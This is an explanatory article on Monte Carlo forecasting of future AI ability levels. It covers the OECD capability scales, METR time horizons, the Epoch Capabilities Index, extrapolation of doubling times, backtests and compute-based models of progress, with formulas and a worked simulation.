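# Monte Carlo simulation of future AI ability levels and the rates of progress it requires

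## Ability levels, rates of progress and Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation is a way to calculate with quantities that nobody knows exactly. The forecaster gives a range of values for each quantity, and a probability for each part of the range, instead of a single best guess. A computer then picks one value from each range at random, works out the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of answers in which something happens is an estimate of its probability. Physicists developed the method in the 1940s, and engineers and insurers now use it routinely. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it turns uncertain estimates of how fast AI systems improve into probabilities that they will reach a certain ability by a certain date.

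A Monte Carlo simulation of future AI ability levels needs a starting level and a rate of progress, both measured on a scale. Scales for AI abilities are much less settled than scales for temperature or weight. Those in use differ in how many abilities they cover and how often people have used them to measure AI.

### Nine abilities on five levels

The broadest set of scales comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. In June 2025 the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. These are nine five-level scales, each covering one human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped construct the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

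Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, while a level 5 system can do everything that the corresponding human ability allows. On the language scale, for example, a level 1 system matches keywords, as a simple web search does. A level 2 system produces grammatical sentences, and a level 3 system reliably gets the meaning right, drawing on many bodies of text. A level 4 system interprets context properly and copes with languages that have little written material. A level 5 system can handle tone and humour, think critically, and learn any language in real time from a small sample.

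The OECD's ratings as of November 2024 are below, each with the main strength or shortfall that the experts saw.

| Ability | Level | The best systems in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Handled meaning reliably; reasoned poorly and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Detected emotion from tone and context; perceived little else of a social situation |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solved professional problems stated in the field's own formal terms |
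| Creativity | 3 | Produced valuable, novel and sometimes surprising work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitored their own understanding; struggled to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalised from huge data sets; did not learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Coped with modest changes in lighting and appearance |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handled varied shapes in controlled spaces, without time pressure |
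| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Did short, well-defined tasks in mostly static places |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, largely because of how the group built the scales. For each ability, the group listed the main steps from the past to full human equivalence, with the steps already taken at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top. So a rating of 2 in both manipulation and problem solving does not show that robot arms and planning software have made equal progress.

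The rule for awarding a level is also imprecise. The OECD requires a system to possess most aspects of a level's description, consistently and reliably, in its overview, but all aspects in its chapter on method. Language models only just reached level 3 for language. For metacognition, the OECD gives a rating of 2 in the overview but places GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3 in its fuller account of the scale. A forecaster's starting value is therefore a whole number, though the ability could be anywhere between that number and the next.

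The nine ratings describe more than one AI system. The 3 in creativity is for AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while typical language models received a 2. The 2 in problem solving is for symbolic planners, an older kind of program that searches through explicit rules. The experts thought language models too brittle for it. The nine simulated levels therefore describe the best the field can do in each ability separately, and there may be no single system that has them all.

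Some of the ratings are better supported than others. For vision, the OECD's specialists sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three applications at level 4 and none at level 5, and the specialists chose level 3 as the highest at which some systems perform robustly. No comprehensive test exists for creativity. For knowledge, learning and memory, the experts judged systems by their design, asking what kinds of information each could store, retrieve and learn.

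No later ratings seem to have come out. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD planned to update the scales in early 2026 and, in the next edition, to rate "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper published that February, still used the late-2024 figures. In June 2026 the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, which builds on the indicators, but no new ratings. A simulation based on these levels must therefore start in November 2024 or include a guess at what has happened since.

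### The time horizon

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, uses a quite different scale, with readings for models going back to 2019. It expresses the difficulty of what an AI system can do in units of human working time. By the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time, where "length" means how long a human expert needs. (An agent is a model with tools and the freedom to take many steps in a row.)

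To get there, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length. The collection grew from 170 to 228 tasks with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and most of it is software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One can write it as

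$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p(t)* the chance that the model succeeds, and *β* the steepness of the fall. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is shorter by a factor of $2^{\ln 4/\beta}$. If *β* were 0.7, that factor would be about four.

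The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI system works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

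The scale also has a practical ceiling. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it is running out of the second kind. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is nearly four doublings wide, so there is already a lot of uncertainty about current ability before forecasting begins.

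### The latent capability score

Most of what researchers know about AI abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it, and their scores are then too similar to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale that covers a wider range of ability. A model's position on such a scale is called its latent capability score, where "latent" means that it can't be observed directly.

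The statistics come from educational testing, where the same problem arises with students who sat different exams. Suppose models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another. Then B's results link A to C, even though those two never met the same question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute does this for its own score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model *m* has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$. With a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, the expected score is

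$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

and the computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results at once. This is the same curve as in METR's method. The difference is that METR measures the difficulty of a task beforehand, with a stopwatch and a human, whereas here the difficulties come out of the fit together with the capabilities.

The formula uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A value of 140 means little on its own, so Epoch AI publishes curves that convert index values into expected scores on each benchmark. Because the index gives each model a single number, a model that writes well but interprets images poorly can score the same as one that does both passably.

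### What a rate of progress is on each scale

On the OECD's scales, a rate of progress would be measured in levels per year. This rate has not been measured, because that requires at least two sets of ratings made by the same rule and only one exists. Until a second appears, forecasters have to estimate the rate another way, perhaps by asking experts or by rating the systems of earlier years. It is also doubtful whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is the same size as the step from level 4 to level 5.

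For time horizons, the natural unit of progress is doublings per year, or its inverse, the doubling time. Lee gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. This tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings in 21 months, or one doubling roughly every 6.3 months. METR fits a line through many leading models, which is more reliable than using two. Counting in doublings treats the move from one minute to two as equal to the move from 8 hours to 16. This is a choice about what "steady progress" means, but it has fit the data well so far.

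Progress on the latent capability score is measured in points per year. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. The individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, and at 14 points a year, five points is more than four months of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability rises in a straight line over time. The method uses no release dates, so it does not force the scores to follow that line.

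Rates of progress have been measured only on scales that mainly cover what software agents and language models do, not on those that include social interaction and robotics. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Anyone who simulates all nine abilities therefore has to borrow some of the rates or guess them.

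### The simulation, step by step

The first step is to choose a model, meaning a formula that leads from inputs to an answer. For a time horizon the simplest is

$$H(T) = H_0 \times 2^{T/D}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, *T* the number of months ahead and *D* the doubling time. For a level on a five-level scale it could be $x(T) = x_0 + rT$, with *r* in levels per year, *T* in years and a stop at 5.

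Next, the forecaster assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input. In an invented example, the horizon is now 10 hours and the forecaster wants to estimate it 24 months from now. They think the doubling time is most likely around 6 months, with an 80% chance that it lies between 4 and 9. A lognormal distribution fits these estimates. It is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so it rules out negative doubling times and places 4 and 9 months equally far from 6, since each differs from 6 by a factor of 1.5.

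The computer then draws a doubling time for each run. If the first draw is 8 months, the horizon doubles three times in two years and ends at 80 hours. If the second is 4.8 months, it doubles five times and ends at 320 hours. After 10,000 runs, the computer sorts the results from lowest to highest. The 5,000th is the median, about 160 hours. The 1,000th is the 10th percentile, about 64 hours, which means that a tenth of the runs end below it. The 9,000th is the 90th percentile, about 640 hours. The range between these two percentiles is the 80% interval. About 2,400 of the 10,000 runs end above 320 hours, so the simulated chance of passing that mark is 24%.

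This small example has only one uncertain input, so one could find the same percentiles by hand. Simulation is more useful when several inputs are uncertain. If the starting horizon is also uncertain, each run draws a value for it too. With nine abilities, each run draws nine starting levels and nine rates, and produces a complete profile. The forecaster can then count the runs in which, for example, language and manipulation both reach level 4, a count that no one can work out from each ability's percentiles alone.

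Percentiles summarize the runs better than the average does, because a few runs with very short doubling times end at extremely long horizons and dominate the mean. If the doubling time is lognormal, the true mean is infinite, so the median converges as runs are added but the average never does.

Since the draws are random, a second simulation with the same inputs will give slightly different results. For probabilities the size of this sampling error is easy to state. Each run either produces the event or doesn't, like a toss of a biased coin, and the share of *N* independent runs that do has a standard error of

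$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where *p* is the true probability under the model. With *p* = 0.1 and 10,000 runs this is 0.003, so the simulation will nearly always print something between 9.4% and 10.6%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Rare events need more care: if *p* is one in a thousand, 10,000 runs will contain only about ten cases, and the standard error is then about a third of the probability itself.

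For most purposes, then, a laptop can make the sampling error negligible in seconds, but more runs do not improve the inputs. Suppose an ability has a rating of 2 and its rate of progress is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 levels a year. If it starts at exactly 2.0, it needs at least 0.4 levels a year to reach level 4 within five years, and the chance of that is 25%. If it starts just short of 3, it needs only a little over 0.2, and the chance is about 75%. Both starting points are compatible with the published rating of 2. A forecaster who spreads the starting point evenly between 2 and 3 will get 50%, with a standard error of half a percentage point at 10,000 runs. A million runs would cut the standard error to a twentieth of a point, but the 50% would still depend just as much on the assumed starting point.

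The random draws represent parameter uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a starting level or a doubling time. Structural uncertainty is the possibility that the formula itself is wrong. If doubling times shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, or lengthen as money runs short, then no constant *D* is right, and the simulation will produce an interval around the wrong curve. It helps to write down several formulas and choose one at random for each run, but forecasters still have to decide how likely each formula is to be chosen.

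Forecasters disagree most about where the rates should come from. Some measure how fast each ability has improved in recent years and assume that rate will continue. Others simulate what drives progress, such as computing power, better algorithms and the help that AI systems give to AI research. Still others ask experts what they expect and use their answers as the probability distributions. Hobbs and colleagues think there is too little evidence to assign any probabilities. They instead describe four plausible futures for 2030, from no further progress to a sharp acceleration, and give a level for each of the nine abilities in each future.

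## The case for carrying each ability's measured rate forward

Past progress is the obvious source for a rate of future progress. Carrying a measured rate forward requires only a series of dated test results and a line fitted through them, without an explanation of why AI improves.

People who favour this approach like how easy it is to check. METR publishes its results and its analysis code, so outsiders can redo the calculation, and several have. They can also test the forecasts quickly. If the trend line predicts a time horizon of 20 hours by December, someone can compare that with the measured time horizon in December.

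The approach does assume a shape for the trend line, and the evidence for that shape is fairly good. METR compared three shapes for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Like the latent capability score, time horizons are calculated without release dates, so the calculation can't force this result, as two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). An S-shaped curve that levels off later is harder to exclude, because its first half looks just like an exponential. METR does not fit one, since small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

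Simulating the causes of progress would require a separate forecast for each cause, whereas release date is a proxy for all of them. If spending on chips and the supply of research ideas keep growing roughly as they have, the trend line will hold without an estimate of either. If they don't, it will fail, and we can't tell from the line when that will happen.

### From test results to a doubling time

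The standard example is the paper that introduced the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, and drew on more than 800 timed human attempts. Once each model has a 50% time horizon, the rest is an ordinary straight-line fit:

$$\log_2 H_i = a + b\,d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

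Here $H_i$ is the horizon of model *i*, $d_i$ its release date in years, and $\varepsilon_i$ its distance from the line. The base-2 logarithm of the horizon rises by one each time the horizon doubles, so *b* is the number of doublings per year and 1/*b* is the doubling time in years. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about 1.76 doublings a year. The models range from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes.

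The error bars come from a bootstrap, a Monte Carlo method that shows how much an estimate depends on which data happened to be available. The computer draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed. It draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. Then it refits every model's curve and the line, and records the doubling time. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days.

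That is much tighter than you might expect from the error bars on individual models, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. If a resample happens to contain easy tasks, all the models' horizons rise together, which raises the whole line but barely changes its slope.

Resampling tasks captures only some of the uncertainty, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis. They resampled the models, varied the task weights, and multiplied each human completion time by a random error. For each run, they calculated when AI systems would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warn that this interval does not account for their main concerns, that the trend may change and that it may not carry over from test tasks to real work.

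The doubling time has changed little under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human times as estimates instead of known numbers, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if stronger people did the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

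A bigger difficulty is that the measured rate depends on the period and the tasks used. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks alone cut that figure by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and estimated the others.

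So a forecaster who wants to carry the measured rate forward must first choose a stretch of history to measure it on. The long stretch has more models in it, and the short one is closer to the future. (Whether the faster recent doublings amount to a lasting acceleration is a dispute of its own.)

A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to fit a flexible curve relating the human time for a task to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model that has reached 3 minutes is therefore most of the way to 30, while getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger step, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and the best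 models had already passed the flat stretch for software by the end of 2024. The flat stretch could matter more for abilities that still have horizons of about 2 minutes, if their tasks behave the same way.

### Rates outside software

In July 2025 METR extended the idea to other kinds of work, and Hobbs and colleagues tabulated the results in their OECD paper. The first two columns of numbers below come from that paper. The last is an extrapolation of how many months from mid-2025 it would take the horizon to reach 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) if the doubling time never changed.

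| Kind of task | 50% time horizon, minutes | Doubling time, months | Months to 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Software | 137 | 7 | 43 |
| Mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Driving | 93 | 20 | 135 |
| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 | 60 |
| Computer use | 1.8 | 4 | 50 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 | 75 |

The abilities' rates of progress vary much less than their levels, which differ by a factor of about 400. Apart from driving, every doubling time is between 2.5 and 7 months. This gives some support for carrying the rates forward, because it suggests that steady doubling is not limited to programming.

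The data outside software are thin, though. METR timed people on software tasks, but for the other rows it relied on existing benchmarks and estimated how long their tasks take. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting task lengths from AI models' results, criticises these estimates for depending on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and strong assumptions about how the tasks are built. An error that is the same for all tasks would shift only the level, but one that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. Without timing people, there is no good way to tell whether the estimates contain such an error.

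Some rows are also hard to interpret as task lengths. Nobody spends 12 hours on a single science exam question, so the 741 minutes presumably come from extending a curve far beyond the longest question in the test. Driving for 167 hours without a mistake looks more like repeating a short task than like a month-long software project, because it requires great reliability but the last hour is no harder than the first. METR's rule counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The robots are simulated, so their row is weak evidence of how real robots would handle worn joints or slippery floors.

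The table has no row for social interaction, creativity or metacognition. Borrowing a rate from another ability would fill the gap, but the method would then lose its main attraction, its use of measured rates.

### Three abilities carried forward

If the target for software, computer use and driving is 10,000 minutes each, software has to grow from 137 minutes by a factor of 73. That is 6.19 doublings, which take 43 months at 7 months each, until early 2029. Computer use needs 12.44 doublings at 4 months each, or 50 months. Driving needs only 6.75 doublings, but at 20 months each they take 135 months, until late 2036.

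Computer use starts with a horizon 76 times shorter than software's but reaches the target only seven months later, because in this kind of calculation the rate matters much more than the starting level. If computer use had a horizon of 3.6 minutes instead of 1.8, it would need one fewer doubling and reach the target 4 months sooner. If its doubling time were 5 months instead of 4, it would get there 12 months later. This dependence on the rate favors the approach for software, where the doubling time is the more reliable of METR's two measurements, but weakens it in the other domains, where the rates are doubtful and the horizons often have further to grow.

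To turn this into a simulation, give each doubling time a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.3, which is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. For software, the doubling time then falls between 4.8 and 10.3 months in 80% of runs. The loop is short:

```
start   = {software: 137, computer_use: 1.8, driving: 93}   # minutes
typical = {software: 7,   computer_use: 4,   driving: 20}   # months

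repeat 10,000 times:
    for each ability:
        D      = typical[ability] * exp(0.3 * standard_normal())
        months = D * log2(10000 / start[ability])
        store months for this ability and this run

for each ability:
    sort the stored months
    report the 1,000th, the 5,000th and the 9,000th
```

For software, the 80% interval is about 29 to 64 months, or from the end of 2027 to late 2030. For computer use it is 34 to 73 months, and for driving it is 92 to 198 months. Using the same spread for all three understates the uncertainty for computer use and driving, which have little data behind them.

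The spread of 0.3 is a judgement. The bootstrap range from Kwa and colleagues, 166 to 240 days, corresponds to a spread of only about 0.09, which would narrow the software interval to roughly 38 to 49 months. Choosing 0.3 means assuming that most of the uncertainty is about whether the past rate will continue at all, rather than about the sampling of tasks. Kwa and colleagues believe that too, but they can't estimate the size of that uncertainty from their data.

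The same runs also give probabilities for combinations of abilities. Computer use reaches the target before software in about 37% of runs, even though its median arrival is later. Both reach it within 60 months in about 63% of runs if the program draws their doubling times independently, and in about 73% if one random factor speeds up or slows down both. The loop above draws them independently only because that is simplest to code.

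### What has happened since mid-2025

METR has continued to measure software, so at least that part of the example can be checked against later results. The 137-minute horizon was for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. At one doubling every 7 months, the best horizon should have been a little over 4 hours by February 2026. That month, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the confidence interval, 5 hours, was above the projection.

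Some of that gap comes from how the horizons were measured. On the enlarged set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes rather than 137, and growth at the old rate from there gives about 6.5 hours in February, which is inside the interval. One model's horizon, estimated with such wide error bars, isn't enough to refute a doubling time.

Redoing the forecast from 214 minutes with each of METR's newer rates is more informative. The target is then 5.55 doublings away. Counting from August 2025, the forecast reaches the target in 36 months (August 2028) with the doubling time of 196 days measured since 2019, in 24 months (August 2027) with 131 days, and in 16 months (December 2026) with 89 days.

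For November 2026, the same three rates imply horizons of about 18, 40 and 126 hours. Direct measurements of horizons that long are unreliable, but Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate indirectly that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, apparently at a 50% success rate. Naam reports this estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in order to attack it. If it is about right, the middle rate has been the most accurate of the three. But that rate reaches the target after 24 months, before the example's 80% interval begins at 29 months. The interval may therefore have been too narrow, or at least in the wrong place, even with a spread three times as wide as the measured error.

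Experienced forecasters had the same problem. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent doublings had been quicker, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 was then released, and in early March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. By Todd's estimate, the horizon would end the year between her median and her 80th percentile, so her range has held up better than she feared.

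Naam's own objection is to the whole scale. OpenAI and Google have released figures on how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their staff actually give them. Naam calculates from these figures that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the agents' favour) and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

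Part of the difference in level arises because METR uses people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A factor of 18 would account for about half of Naam's gap. They also found that models do worse on messier tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but have improved on them at a similar pace. If real work followed the same pattern, a forecaster could lower the starting level and keep the measured rate.

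Naam's claim about slow growth is a more direct challenge to the approach, and the evidence on it is mixed. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of 2 to 4 hours in October, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. On tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which means the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as the rate in the worked example. However, OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the two months may not be directly comparable. If the researchers moved on to harder tasks, the true rate was even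 faster.

METR has meanwhile rebuilt its measurements. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that the models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rate measured on programs that a computer can check may be the wrong rate for abilities like these.

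### Backtests

The outcome of one forecast is a single data point. A backtest produces more by making forecasts using only the data available at some earlier date and comparing them with what followed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks.

Two of the methods predict the benchmark score directly, from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The other four first predict a measure of general capability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. One such measure is the model's chess-style Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between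 models as a single number can.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method on the first group to predict the second, then on the first two to predict the third, and so on. They counted only frontier models in the comparison. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), where 1 is the whole range from 0% to 100%.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
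|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method, which forecast from release date through PC-1, was typically off by about 8 percentage points. In both two-step methods, release date gave better forecasts than training computation, which is some support for using the date as a proxy for the causes of progress. That support is limited because there were few frontier models to average over, each forecast reached only as far as the next group of models, and training computation is just one of the causes.

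Since PC-1 requires many benchmark results for each model, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their actual forecasts. They predicted that by January 2026 a model would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with simple tools and 87% with the best available tools. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high, which is within the usual error. The gap between the two forecasts matters as much as either one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones, so a measured rate of progress always partly reflects improvement in the tools around the model.

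*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* carries a single rate forward on its latent capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so the paper forecasts a gain each year about as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the rescaled index that Epoch AI now publishes, this would be about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI reports for the period since late 2024. The iXBT report gives 16.4 points a year for OpenAI's internal version of the index since August 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's version has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

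The paper also converts capability scores into time horizons. For models that have both a capability score *C* and a horizon *H* from METR, the fitted relation is

$$H = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

with *H* in minutes. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

The extrapolation ends in October 2028, at a capability of about 4.4, up from 2.65 for GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the horizon at that level as 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That figure needs some care, because putting 4.4 into the formula yields about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Either way, the horizon is far longer than the month of work in the example above.

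By the same formula, a month-long horizon of 10,000 minutes corresponds to a capability of about 3.74. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach that level two years after GPT-5, in August 2027. METR's 131-day doubling time leads to the same date. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the formula is based on METR's horizons, but the rates come from largely different tests.

The paper includes a small backtest of its own. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The researchers chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models were about to appear. Such a small error while training methods were changing is one of the better arguments for trusting the line, although the error was in the same direction as Cotra's.

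### Several abilities in one simulation

The idea of a model that covers several abilities at once is more than ten years old. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), the policy researcher Miles Brundage complained that people rarely specified their claims about the pace of AI well enough for anyone to test or extrapolate them. He proposed more rigorous models of progress, including the relationships between different subfields of AI. There was little data for such a model at the time, and the first system on METR's chart did not appear until four years later.

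Measured rates for separate abilities are now easier to find than joint forecasts. METR's study across domains supplies separate rates, but these do not determine how often two abilities will be ahead of schedule together. Pimpale and colleagues come closer to a joint forecast. They ran 10,000 bootstrap samples to forecast when agents would reach a high score on each of three tests, in software, cybersecurity and machine learning research. However, all three forecasts depend on the same predicted Elo rating, so they cannot represent a model that improves at cybersecurity but not at research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise gives each model a single number, and lists a version with several dimensions as future work. Hobbs and colleagues describe all nine OECD abilities together, but without probabilities.

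A forecaster can build a joint simulation from these parts by adding rows to the loop above. Several independent analyses support a rate for software, though the choice of period still changes the answer by more than a year. Computer use, web navigation and driving have rough rates from a single study. Social interaction, creativity and metacognition have no measured rates, so the forecaster would have to make up numbers for them, and the program would run on those numbers without any error.

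## The case for simulating the causes of progress

A trend continues only as long as its causes do. Growth in METR's time horizons should slow if chip production or investment slows, and speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Anyone who extends the current trend is assuming that these effects will roughly cancel out.

The trend has to bend eventually. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the causes of progress and comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In late 2025 the group estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would pass $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. Revenue helps pay for chips, so spending on chips can't keep growing at its recent pace much beyond 2031 unless AI makes the whole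 economy grow far faster.

People who model the causes of progress still use measured trends. The AI Futures Model, for example, starts from METR's data. But these modelers also explain when the trend should change, and they can estimate effects that can't be read off a trend line, such as how much later AI would reach some level if a company postponed a training run.

### Effective compute and the research loop

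Most of these models are built around effective compute, *E*. It is the physical computation *C* that goes into training, multiplied by the efficiency *A* of the algorithms:

$$E(t) = C(t) \times A(t)$$

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train a model that would previously have needed twice as many. Growth factors multiply too, so if *C* grows 4.5-fold a year and *A* grows 2.5-fold, *E* grows about 11-fold.

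A separate formula converts effective compute into an ability level. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the latent capability score described earlier. It assumes the score rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in training computation. The project calibrates this relationship with two measurements, the best score at the time (161) and the rate at which it was growing (15 points a year).

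Modellers usually forecast physical computation separately, from money, chips and power. Algorithmic efficiency comes out of research, for which they borrow an equation from the economics of growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where *R* is research output and *δ* a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and stands for duplicated effort. If it were 0.5, four times the research would bring only twice the progress. The exponent *β* stands for ideas getting harder to find. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data, and each further improvement takes more work.

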